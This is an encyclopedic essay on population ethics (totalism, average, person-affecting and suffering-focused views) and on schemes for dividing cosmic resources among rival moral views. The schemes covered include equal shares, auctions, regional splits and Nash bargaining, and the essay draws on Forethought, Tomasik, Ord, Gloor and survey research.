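# Dividing future resources among people with rival population ethics

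## Rival views about creating people, and the proposal to divide resources

Population ethics is the study of how to judge outcomes or choices that differ in how many people exist or in who exists. Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) established the field in its present form. Its problems arise when a couple wonders whether to have another child, and in policy on population growth or the risk of human extinction. They become much larger when they concern cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy in space that a technologically advanced civilisation could reach and use. People who agree about most of what matters on Earth can disagree completely about whether anyone should live in space, how many people should live there, and what risk of misery is acceptable.

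Some writers propose dividing resources without settling that disagreement. A treaty, a government or an AI acting for many people would split the resources into shares, and each holder, whether a person or a group, would use its share according to its own view. Most of the work on this idea consists of philosophical argument, bargaining theory and scenario writing, so many of the examples are invented.

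### One galaxy, three plans

In one invented case, ten billion people live in and around the solar system at a welfare level of +60, on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (a life neither good nor bad) to +100. They can reach one empty galaxy and are considering three plans for it, none of which would affect anyone already alive.

- The crowded plan creates ten trillion people. Nine in ten live at +50 and one in ten at −50.
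- The select plan creates one billion people, all at +95.
- The empty plan creates nobody.

Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so adding happy lives makes it better. The crowded plan adds 450 trillion units of happiness and 50 trillion of suffering, a net gain of 400 trillion. The select plan adds 95 billion. A totalist therefore ranks the crowded galaxy first, with more than four thousand times the net gain of the select one, and the empty galaxy last. Totalists count a person's happiness equally whether or not that person was going to exist anyway. The best-known objection is that this leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of perfectly happy ones.

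On the average view, an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone in it. The select plan raises the average from 60 to about 63 and the crowded plan lowers it to about 40, so the ranking from best to worst is select, empty, crowded. This ranking depends on the welfare of the original ten billion. If they lived at +30 instead, the crowded plan would give the highest average of the three. The average view can also count adding a miserable person as an improvement. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) gives the case of ten extremely unhappy people joined by an eleventh who is slightly less unhappy. The eleventh person raises the average, so on this view the world has improved. Moral philosophers tend to reject the average view because of such cases.

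On a person-affecting view, what matters is how existing or sure-to-exist people fare, so creating extra happy people is not in itself good. As Jan Narveson put it in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." One argument for this view starts from the premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. An inhabitant of the select galaxy would not exist under the empty plan and so, according to the argument, has no level of welfare there to compare with, which means the select plan makes nobody better or worse off. Few philosophers find it equally intuitive that creating a miserable life is neutral, and the usual position is an asymmetry on which adding unhappy people is bad but adding happy people is neither good nor bad. On that version, the crowded plan comes last because of its trillion miserable inhabitants, and the choice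 between the other two depends on what the ten billion people already alive would like. Some critics claim that the asymmetry commits its believers to welcoming human extinction, since the future will surely contain some terrible lives and the good ones would do nothing to offset them, though its defenders dispute this.

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, to varying degrees. Let *w* be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The crowded plan is then worth 450 − 50*w* trillion units, which is positive only if *w* is below nine. A totalist sets *w* at one. Someone who sets it at ten would rather leave the galaxy empty than crowd it, but would still favour the select plan over an empty galaxy. On the strictest versions, only suffering counts, so the select galaxy can at best tie with an empty one. A life at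 +95 presumably includes some suffering, so in practice the strict view favours creating nobody. One objection to the strict view is that it counts a life of 95 per cent happiness and 5 per cent suffering as bad on balance, even if the person living it is thankful for it.

Each of these views has a consequence that many people find unacceptable, and forty years of argument have not settled which view is right. Caviola and colleagues note that there may be no way to keep all the intuitions behind both totalism and the average view.

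### Linear and satiable preferences

People with these rival views also differ in how much they value additional resources, and the case for dividing resources depends heavily on this difference. A party has linear preferences if doubling its resources always doubles their value to it. It has satiable preferences if a limited amount satisfies them almost completely. Totalists have close to linear preferences, because two similar galaxies hold about twice as many happy people as one. Someone who wants a long and good life for friends and descendants in a thriving society has preferences closer to satiable.

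For example, let *x* be the fraction of all cosmic resources that a party controls, and suppose the linear party values its share at *x* and the satiable party values its share at *x*/(*x* + 0.001), where the constant is arbitrary. With one per cent of the resources, the linear party gets one per cent of the value it would get from controlling everything, while the satiable party gets about 91 per cent.

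Linear preferences need not be altruistic. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Forethought expects that in a very rich society, most resources will go toward satisfying whichever preferences diminish most slowly with wealth, and those preferences need not be moral ones.

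### Why divide at all

Forethought also gives a simple example in which most people have common-sense ideas about a good society, which one galaxy could satisfy, and a small group are totalists. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the totalists take every other galaxy within reach. Each side gets a future close to the best it could have hoped for. If either side had controlled everything, the other would have lost nearly all it cared about, and the winner would have gained very little.

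Forethought doubts that waiting for better arguments and much better advisers would bring people to agree. Much present agreement concerns health, wealth and freedom, which help with almost any goal, and it may disappear once people have plenty of these and start to pursue their final aims. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people who begin with different intuitions and different ideas of what counts as good reflection could still reach very different conclusions. Even two converts to classical utilitarianism would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. This is a forecast about conditions nobody has seen, and it could be wrong. Still, a plan for the future that works only if everyone comes to agree is fragile, and dividing resources does not require agreement about ethics.

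### Gloor's framework

The arguments so far leave open whether population ethics has a right answer. Lukas Gloor thinks that some of its central questions have none. He has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. His framework gives totalists and their opponents a reason to tolerate each other that does not depend on anyone's bargaining power.

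Gloor holds that nothing is good in itself, and that things are good when they stand in the right relation to someone's interests or goals. This view comes partly from the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares creating a person with making a promise. People who make a promise have a reason to keep it, but no one has a reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Likewise, a person's happiness matters if the person exists, but that alone gives no one a reason to create the person. Gloor also takes from the philosopher David Heyd the idea that, until there is someone for whom a world could be good or bad, there is no basis for judging a populated world better than an empty one.

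When the set of people is fixed and their goals are settled, their interests give fairly clear moral guidance. Gloor distinguishes two levels of morality. Minimal morality is "don't be a jerk". It means respecting other people's goals when they differ from one's own, even with no prospect of a favour in return, and it asks little enough that everyone can be held to it. Ambitious morality is for those who want to go further and do the most altruistic thing they can. With a fixed population, this means something like helping everyone get what they want.

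The guidance gives out when the question is whom to create, because neither the number of interests nor their content is settled beforehand. Existing people want one thing or another from the future. Possible people, if one imagines interviewing them, want incompatible things from their creators. One would accept some risk of a bad life for the chance of a good one. Another would not have minded never existing, and asks only that nobody take the risk. Since Gloor recognises no objective value that could rank these requests, an ambitious person has to choose among them, and three of the possible choices are, for Gloor, equally defensible:

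- Subjectivist person-affecting views: concentrate on helping existing and sure-to-exist people, and owe possible people no more than minimal morality.
- Subjectivist totalism: give possible people's appeals the same weight as existing people's, and put first those who would see a happy existence as a benefit.
- Subjectivist anti-natalism: give the appeals the same weight, but put first those who do not mind non-existence and want to avoid a bad life.

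Gloor compares this to athletic fitness. A sprinter and a marathon runner are both fit, and it would be odd to insist that one of them must have misunderstood what fitness is.

In this scheme, ambitious morality fills in what minimal morality leaves open and never overrides it. A subjectivist totalist therefore still owes ordinary consideration to an anti-natalist. Each may try to persuade the other by means acceptable in a civil society, but neither may simply push the other aside. Gloor does not go on to propose dividing galaxies among people with rival views, but doing so would be a small further step. If several plans for an empty galaxy are equally defensible, imposing one of them on everybody looks much like being a jerk.

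Dividing resources faces a difficulty, though, because what holders do with their shares mostly affects beings who do not exist yet. Someone with a suffering-focused view may not regard tolerating a trillion miserable lives as simply respecting another holder's values. Gloor applies minimal morality to newly created minds as well, which would rule out some uses of a share, but concedes that its exact reach is unclear. A totalist who is also a moral realist will not accept the starting point at all.

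### The realist objection

That totalist has a serious complaint. If totalism is true and totalists get a fifth of the galaxies, the other four-fifths go to people who leave them empty, turn them into parks, or use them for a few very rich, happy people. Before any trade between holders, about four-fifths of the value the universe could have had is permanently lost. If a strict suffering-focused view is true instead, every crowded galaxy adds suffering that nothing offsets, and the division permits it. Whichever view is right, most of the universe belongs to people who are wrong. Forethought's own assumptions strengthen the complaint, because the group thinks that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, so being roughly right is not enough to achieve it.

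Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, considered the related worry that bargains between people with different moral views might make the world worse on the objectively correct view, even if nobody holds that view. Ord thought this unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth, so changes that look like improvements on those views should tend to be improvements on the correct one. This reply is reasonable for bargains about charity and diet. It is weaker for bargains about the galaxy, because a totalist and a strict suffering-focused party reach opposite verdicts on the same plan to fill it with people, and they cannot both be close to the truth about that plan.

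A better reply starts from moral uncertainty. Nobody knows which view is true, and a decision-maker who admits this should want to do tolerably well on several of them. Suppose an AI uses the two formulas from earlier, gives 90 per cent credence to the linear view and 10 per cent to the satiable one, and scores the best possible outcome on each view as 1. Giving all the resources to the linear view has an expected score of 0.90. Moving one per cent of them to the satiable view raises it to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.91, or about 0.98. Forethought concludes that a small fraction of cosmic resources could produce a near-best future on many easily satisfied views, and that humanity should aim to use it that way.

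The same arithmetic counts against dividing resources between two linear views. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, an even split scores 0.5, while giving everything to the likelier view scores 0.6. The split guarantees half of the possible value whichever view is true, but a decision-maker who only counts expected value has no interest in that insurance. The calculation also assumes that the best outcome on one view matters as much as the best outcome on another, and Ord points out that nobody has a settled way to make such comparisons between moral theories. A totalist could reasonably object that vastly more is at stake if totalism is true than if it is false, and that scoring both best cases as 1 hides this. Moral uncertainty therefore gives good support to setting some resources aside for satiable views, but rather little to an even split between totalism and an equally expansive rival.

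Another reply is that the realist compares division with a universe governed by the true view, which is not an available option, when the realistic alternative is that some faction wins and imposes whatever it believes. As Forethought observes, even if there are moral truths, people may learn them and remain unmoved, or avoid learning them because they suspect the truth would be inconvenient.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, calculates the value of that contest in an invented case. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to remove most of these ecosystems. Each side has an even chance of being first to control an artificial general intelligence and, through it, the future. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care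 more about large animals and variety than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore eliminate 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Both sides might then value the settlement at 60, and they would be certain to get it.

The extra ten points exist because each side can secure what it cares about most and give way on the rest. Parties with strictly linear and strictly opposed aims can't gain from such trades. They value half the galaxies for certain exactly as much as an even chance of all of them, so their only reason to settle is to avoid the damage a struggle would do. Tomasik also describes agents who would rather gamble, though he thinks they are rare. If the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, an even chance of all the matter *M* would be worth *M*²/2, while a guaranteed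 half would be worth *M*²/4. A more common problem is that the stronger side gets more in such a bargain because it would be more likely to win a fight, and a faction that expects to win easily has less reason to offer its opponents anything.

The realist objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims that dividing resources is the best possible outcome. It is a much weaker argument for letting one party decide for everybody, because it works only if that party has the right view, and each side expects that only its own view is right.

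### How far ordinary people disagree

A division of resources among the general public would have to accommodate the public's own views, which cannot be inferred from philosophers' disputes. Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments with Americans, each with 157 to 825 participants after exclusions, and the results do not fit neatly into any of the philosophers' categories.

They first tested how people weigh suffering against happiness. In one experiment, 474 people thought about a world in which some experiences felt like falling in love and others like torture. About half read that each of the 1,000 inhabitants was either always happy or always unhappy, and stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The mean answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other participants, who read that every inhabitant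 had a mixture of both experiences, gave almost the same figure. Torture may be a more intense experience than falling in love, so a later experiment with 278 people used mild experiences, with the good and the bad described as equally strong. The mean requirement fell to about 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51, which is where a totalist would draw the line. The average participant therefore gave suffering some extra weight, but a large minority gave it none.

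To the researchers' surprise, participants thought that adding a happy person improves the world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsens it. In one study, 157 people imagined a world of one million inhabitants at level 0 and rated the effect of adding one more, on a seven-point scale with 4 as "equally good". The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy newcomer and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. A follow-up with 369 people found the same symmetry, both for an empty world and for one with ten billion inhabitants. Earlier work by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. When asked about a couple considering another child, nearly 75 per cent of people thought that both the child's possible happiness and its possible suffering were relevant, and only 15 per cent thought that suffering alone was. On this evidence, only a minority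 of people accept person-affecting neutrality, which philosophers tend to treat as the intuitive starting point.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, sent the paper to two experts. One of them, Stijn Bruers, says in The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical* that he has only weak confidence in the neutrality and symmetry results, because he thinks people's answers probably vary with the set of populations they can choose from. Someone who sees that valuing new happy lives leads towards the Repugnant Conclusion might switch to the asymmetry. Reinstein, who wrote the synthesis of the two evaluations, considers the paper a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

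The question about size is the most relevant to cosmic resources. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of anything. When the inhabitants were happy, participants preferred 10,000 of them to 1,000 (a mean of 5.12, where 7 is a strong preference for the larger number). Between one billion and ten billion, they slightly preferred one billion (3.71). The standard deviation of that last answer was 1.99, about what it would be if replies were spread evenly across all seven points, so the mean is near the middle even though some people had strong preferences in each direction. When the inhabitants were unhappy, the preference for the smaller civilisation grew stronger as the numbers rose. The median participant put the ideal size of a happy civilisation on the order of one million.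 If people meant that literally, their preferences about population are highly satiable. However, some commented that they worried about overcrowding, despite being told there would be none, and the instructions did not rule out other civilisations elsewhere.

People gave weight to both average and total happiness. A sample of 461 leaned towards a population of 100,000 people at +90 over one of 1,000 at +100, but preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at +50. In the last experiment, 482 participants compared 1,000 people with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 in a milder state. When the original 1,000 were at −100, participants tended to prefer adding people at −10, −50 or even −90, apparently because this improved the average. Yet when asked in general terms about adding such unhappy people, they said it was bad, and 35 per cent of them gave a totalist answer to the general question and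 an averagist answer to the concrete ones. Instructions to think hard rather than go with a gut reaction shifted answers towards totals. Only a minority answered as strict averagists or strict totalists would. When the added people were at +10 or −10, for example, 40 per cent gave the most extreme averagist answer and 7 per cent the most extreme totalist one.

Wording and setting may matter even more when people imagine creating others themselves. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the suffering-focused Center for Reducing Suffering, cites another study by Caviola and colleagues, in which people on average wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The ratio was three to one when the question was only whether a world was better than nothing. The organisation acknowledges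 that studies asking directly about space colonisation would help. If an AI dividing resources used one question to sort people into totalists and others, it would misclassify many of them, and the results would depend on whether it asked before or after they had reflected.

### Origins of the proposal

In 2013 Tomasik, whose priority is reducing suffering, suggested that the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before anyone launched the first self-replicating probes. Each faction could take its own region, or all of them could agree on a single compromise payload to send everywhere. In 2015 Ord set out the theory of moral trade in the journal *Ethics*. In a moral trade, each party accepts the exchange because it makes the world better by that party's own moral view. Forethought combined the two ideas in 2025 and asked how much of the future's possible value such bargains could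 secure. The most concrete version came in 2026 with AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. It has a supplement on governing space, and an early critic objected in *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* that the arrangement would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights over galaxies. The supplement also mentions in passing that every probe might carry a "nightwatchman", an AI that would stop a colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought discusses that idea in a separate essay, *A nightwatchman on every probe*.

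## How the shares could be set

No law yet divides cosmic resources among people. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the treaty has no rule for sharing them out. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, discusses the treaty alongside a White House proclamation of November 2026 that declares the solar system open for American citizens to explore, use and settle permanently.

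Without a rule, resources go to whoever takes them first. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system. It might gain a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth and outgrow every rival without a fight. Beyond the solar system, Forethought worries about a race in which settlers burn much of what they find to reach the next star sooner. Nobody knows how much would be wasted, but such a race would favour parties that care only about acquiring more. Any scheme for setting shares has to be compared with having no rule, as well as with an ideal division.

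### Five schemes

The choice of scheme can matter more than the number of people on each side. In a hypothetical society, totalists make up 10 per cent of the population and own 5 per cent of the wealth. Everyone else has satiable preferences and would spend only 5 per cent of their wealth on space. The table gives the share that totalists would get under each scheme, before any resale.

| Scheme | Resources | Recipients | Timing | Totalists' share |
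|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | All reachable galaxies | Every living person | At once | 10% |
| Shares that follow wealth | All reachable galaxies | Owners, in proportion to wealth | At once | 5% |
| Auction | All reachable galaxies | The highest bidders | At once | About 51% |
| Release in stages | A tenth at a time | Every person alive at each stage | Over centuries or longer | 10% of the first tenth, the rest undecided |
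| Regions by type of value | Near and distant regions separately | Groups with similar values | Before settlement | Nearly everything outside the home region |

Equal shares are the easiest to describe. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, so each of eight billion people would receive the equivalent of two and a half Milky Ways. Equal division doesn't require finding out what anyone believes about population ethics, which is an advantage because survey answers depend so much on wording. A totalist would object that nine-tenths of the galaxies go to people who have little use for them.

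Shares proportional to wealth would be far less equal. Mean wealth is now about $60,000 per person. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own, each would cost roughly $25,000, or about $13,000 if buyers could use only their investable assets. At the higher price, someone with $1,000 could afford a twenty-fifth of a galaxy and someone with $100 billion could afford four million galaxies. All of this assumes that present-day property will still matter, which *On owning galaxies* doubts.

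An auction also favours the rich, but it favours people with linear preferences even more. In the invented society, totalists bid all their wealth, which is 5 per cent of the total, while everyone else bids a twentieth of theirs, which is 4.75 per cent of the total. The totalists, who are a tenth of the population, therefore win just over half the galaxies. People who simply like to collect galaxies would do just as well, since bids depend on wealth and eagerness, not on the bidder's reasons. The auction's fairness also depends on who gets the proceeds. If everyone receives an equal part, people who win no galaxies at least receive some money.

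The price could be well below $25,000 per galaxy, because many bidders will care little about something they must wait billions of years to use. But if the galaxies sold for less than 1 per cent of the world's assets, or about $250 each, a government a thousand years later could easily declare the auction unfair and reverse it.

A variant avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same number of tokens, which can be spent only on galaxies. Nobody has a reason to hold tokens back, so wealth and eagerness no longer matter, but people can still choose what to buy. Those who want a place near Earth would bid up the price of the nearest stars. Totalists care mostly about quantity, so they would buy distant galaxies for fewer tokens each and end up with more than a tenth of the total.

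### The plan in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project classes its space governance supplement as speculative analysis, alongside its work on AI alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington with a discussion of which type of auction decides who gets how many galaxies.

The plan combines several of the schemes above. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the scenario's epilogue gives a broad public claims to space resources, which people may then sell for assets on Earth. Earlier wealth has influence mostly through those sales. The supplement considers making people wait before they may sell. It also considers releasing the resources slowly, with 10 per cent distributed immediately, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium, and so on. The epilogue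 mentions a plan to reserve 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically. The critic finds this reserve unconvincing because people would learn to imitate whatever behaviour earned the reward.

The critic's version of staged release would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each later shell, also 1,000 light-years thick, to some future civic process. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so the first stage would cover only a small part of one galaxy and leave almost everything undecided. A totalist would gain or lose almost nothing in that stage, but a great deal in one that allocated a tenth of all reachable galaxies.

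A treaty between governments could give shares to countries rather than individuals, in proportion to population, and let each country decide how to use its share. That would be much easier to negotiate, but it would give a dictator control over a region that might one day hold more people than have ever lived on Earth. The country's citizens, with their various views on population ethics, might have no say. Forethought regards the right mixture of democracy, markets and AI advice as an open question.

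### Near and distant regions

Dividing resources by type of value takes advantage of the fact that people want different places. Many people care mainly about Earth and its surroundings, while others want to create as much value as possible and don't mind where. Two invented formulas illustrate what both groups could gain from this difference. Suppose the second group, the expansive party, gets a fraction *x* of nearby resources and a fraction *y* of distant resources. The home-loving party's utility is 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), and the expansive party's is *x* + 100*y*. Each party's utility would be 101 if it controlled everything.

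If the two parties split both regions evenly, each scores 50.5. If the home-loving party takes everything nearby and the expansive party takes everything distant, each scores 100. Each then gives up a region that the other values a hundred times more than it does, and loses only about 1 per cent of its best possible outcome. The opposite assignment gives each party a score of 1.

An elaborate version arranges the cosmos in shells around Earth. Ordinary human life continues at the centre without its worst atrocities. Farther out are societies whose members live for centuries or have mechanical bodies, then virtual worlds and minds unlike human ones, and finally matter arranged to produce as much welfare as possible. A simpler version preserves Earth and lets other parties convert everything else. In Forethought's example, which lies between these two, the majority keeps the Milky Way and the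 totalists give up one part in 20 billion of the matter they could have used.

The resources could also be divided by time instead of space, with home-loving people controlling everything for a million years and the expansive parties taking over afterwards. But the expansive parties would then get Earth too. They would gain little from it, and the people living there could lose everything, so a division in space seems clearly better.

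A division into near and distant regions does less to settle disputes among people who all care about the distant ones. Totalists want the distant galaxies full and strict suffering-focused parties want them empty, both because most of the minds would be there. They still have to find another way to divide the outer region. The scheme also doesn't help when two groups want incompatible things in the same place. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the mosque that stands there. It isn't obvious that any number of distant galaxies would compensate either group.

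### Regions or a shared payload

Tomasik's alternative to separate regions is for every probe to carry the same payload to every destination, which would give each party the same fraction of every place. The parties would not have to agree on what each region is worth, which could be difficult before anyone has visited it. No party would be ruined by receiving a region with little usable matter. Tomasik also points out that a uniform payload removes the temptation to colonise more than one's fair share.

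In the example with two formulas, though, a payload that gives each party half of every place leaves both at 50.5, while separate regions would bring both to 100. A payload is a poor choice for people who care where they live or who want a whole region of like-minded neighbours. Parties that value all places equally lose nothing. To a totalist with linear preferences, for example, seven-tenths of every galaxy is worth the same as seven galaxies out of ten. A strict suffering-focused party gains nothing from the mixing, because a trillion miserable lives are equally bad in one galaxy or scattered across a thousand.

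The two methods also require different kinds of agreement. To divide regions, the parties only have to agree on a map, and each can make its own plans later. To send a payload, they have to agree on the whole design before launch, including how much of each system to leave empty. If they could easily agree on that, they would have much less need to divide the resources.

### How an AI could calculate a split

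In the *AI 2040* scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries or companies give their AIs different values, and the AIs resolve the resulting conflicts through economic bargaining that humans cannot follow. But the simplest forms of that bargaining are easy to understand, and they show how a seemingly harmless formula can have drastic results.

An obvious approach is to give each party a weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose two parties have linear preferences. One receives a fraction *x* of the resources and values it at *x*. The other receives 1 − *x* and values it at 1 − *x*. If the AI gives them weights *a* and 1 − *a*, it maximises

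*a*·*x* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*x*.

Only the term (2*a* − 1)*x* depends on the division. When *a* is above one half, this term grows with *x*, so the best choice is *x* = 1. A party with a weight of 0.51 therefore gets every galaxy, leaving none for the party with 0.49. When *a* is exactly one half, every division scores the same. With more parties, the one with the largest weight takes everything, so a group that negotiates for 30 per cent of the weight in such an AI, expecting 30 per cent of the universe, will get nothing if another party has more weight.

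The outcome is different when one party has satiable preferences. Suppose that party values a fraction *s* of the resources at *s*/(*s* + 0.001), as in the earlier illustration, and that it and a linear party have equal weights. The first small slice of resources adds far more value for the satiable party, so the AI gives it resources until another slice would add no more value there than with the linear party. This happens when the satiable party has about 3 per cent of the resources, which already gives it 97 per cent of the value it would get from having them all.

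To divide resources between two linear parties, an AI can maximise a product instead of a sum. It chooses *x* to make

*x*^*a* × (1 − *x*)^(1 − *a*)

as large as possible. The maximum is in the same place if one takes logarithms, which gives *a* ln *x* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*/*x* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *x*), and the solution is *x* = *a*. A party with a weight of 0.3 now receives 30 per cent of the resources. The product falls to zero if either party gets nothing, so a formula of this kind never sacrifices one party completely.

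This is a weighted version of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a bargain. The formula above assumes that each would get nothing.

The product also avoids a problem with weighted sums. If totalists multiply all their utilities by a trillion, on the ground that a trillion times as much is at stake, they win any contest decided by a weighted sum. The same change multiplies every possible product by the same factor, so the best division stays the same. An AI can therefore work out a bargain between totalists and others without first deciding how much a good outcome on one view is worth in units of another. To a totalist, this indifference to scale is the same defect as scoring every view's best case as 1.

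Nash's solution favours the kind of trade that makes regional divisions attractive. In the example of near and distant resources, with an even split as the disagreement point, it gives the home-loving party everything nearby and the expansive party everything distant, and each gains 49.5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained, picks the same division. The token auction is closely related to these methods. When preferences are linear and parties start with nothing, a competitive market with equal token budgets leads to the division that maximises the unweighted product. People can therefore reach that division by buying what they want, without describing their utilities to an AI.

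Parties with equal bargaining weights can receive very unequal shares. Suppose a linear party bargains with the satiable party described earlier, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives the satiable party about 3 per cent of the resources, and each party gets about 97 per cent of the value it would get from controlling everything. If the satiable party wanted much less, its share would be smaller but more generous relative to its needs. For example, if the Milky Way alone would give it 91 per cent of its best possible outcome, Nash's solution would still give it about 45,000 galaxies, because even a small proportional gain for that party outweighs a loss of two parts in a million for the other.

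The satiable party has a reason to lie about its preferences. If it convinces the AI that they are linear, it receives half the universe, which raises its own value from 97 to 99.8 per cent and lowers the other party's from 97 to 50. An AI that uses such a formula would need some way to find out what the parties really want, or a market that penalizes exaggeration. If everyone received an equal share, nobody would gain by lying.

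### What each side would get without a deal

The assumption that everyone gets nothing without a deal strongly affects the result. If the parties would otherwise fight for control, each has some chance of winning everything and will refuse any offer worth less to it than that chance.

For two linear parties that would get *d*₁ and *d*₂ without a deal, the solution gives the first party *d*₁ + *a*(1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂). Each party keeps what it would have had without a deal, and they share the rest according to their weights. Suppose one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a quarter of all the resources. War is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to that side and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to its opponent. A deal saves the quarter that war would destroy. With equal weights, they divide that quarter evenly and end up with 72.5 and 27.5 per cent of the resources. If the AI had set the disagreement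 point at zero for both sides, each would have received half.

Overconfidence can rule out any deal that both sides would accept. If each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a quarter of the resources, each expects to get 0.525 of the original total by fighting, and no division gives both of them that much. If the war would destroy a third of the resources, each would expect only about 0.47, and both would prefer an even split. Tomasik suggests that mistaken or dishonest estimates of strength may partly explain why animals and political movements fight when they could divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning.

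Tomasik works through a fuller example with the deep ecologists and animal welfarists described earlier. This time the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so on the same scale of 0 to 100 the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get a value of *A*, the most that the ecologists can get is 100 − *A*²/100. The curve bends because the welfarists' first gains cost the ecologists little. These are some of the possible deals:

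| Welfarists' value | Ecologists' value | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.24 | 6 | 13.24 | 79.44 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 38 | 85.56 | 18 | 5.56 | 100.08 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the derivative of (*A* − 20)(20 − *A*²/100) to zero gives 3*A*² − 40*A* − 2000 = 0, so the product is largest when the welfarists get *A* = 33⅓ points and the ecologists get about 88.9. The welfarists gain more points over their disagreement point than the ecologists do, but they still end up far behind because they are the weaker side. If the two sides had even chances and faced the same curve, Nash's solution would give the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

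### Rewards for power

Many people will find such a result unjust, because the chance of winning a fight has nothing to do with a view's merits or how many people hold it. Tomasik accepts that this is "might makes right" and sees no way around it, because strong parties will not sign agreements that leave them worse off than fighting would. The animals and the people whom a totalist would like to create have no bargaining power of their own, so their interests affect the deal only if some powerful party cares about them.

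The argument that this is unavoidable is weaker than it looks, because power only limits the range of possible deals. In the table, the ecologists would accept any deal that gives them at least 80, and such a deal could give the welfarists as much as 44.7, more than twice what they expect from a fight. A fair-minded AI could choose any point in the range. Nash's rule is one way to choose, but a rule that favours the weaker side could be just as acceptable to parties that prefer any gain to none. However, if the parties were linear, had directly opposed aims and would waste nothing by fighting, there would be no range, and each party's share would have to equal its chance of winning.

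Dividing resources by bargaining power also creates bad incentives before the bargain. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement itself recognises that people who expect such a division will spend the period of rapid AI progress manoeuvring for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks. An early promise of equal shares, if believed, would remove much of that motive.

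The best time to promise to share is before anyone knows who will win. Two countries with satiable preferences would each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the future to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once only one of them has a superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share. But early bargains disadvantage small, growing movements. Tomasik thinks that concern for wild-animal suffering could become much more powerful, and would not want the movement to settle for too small a share. Its position is like that of start-up founders who receive an offer for their company and may end up with less if they refuse. In 2010 Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google, and two years later its market value was lower than that.

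Bargains among three or more factions are harder to stabilise. Suppose any two of three equally strong factions could defeat the third and take everything. If each starts with a third, two of them can do better by excluding the other and taking half each. The excluded faction can then offer one of them 60 per cent to change sides, and the bargaining can continue this way without end. Whatever the division, some pair of factions could gain by forming a new alliance. The Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party a share based on what it adds on average to a growing coalition, would give each faction a third, but it doesn't stop two of them from leaving. Tomasik notes that when parties can't transfer value without loss, game theorists have at least three rival proposals for dividing the gains among many parties, and these can produce different divisions.

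### Parties who disagree about facts

The calculations so far assume that the parties agree on what each plan would lead to. But some disputes that look like population ethics are partly about how future people would fare. In the invented galaxy, the crowded plan left one person in ten miserable, so anyone who demanded more than nine units of happiness for each unit of suffering would reject it. If only one person in fifty were miserable, even someone who demanded forty would approve. A totalist and a moderately suffering-focused party could disagree about the plan mainly because they expect different rates of misery.

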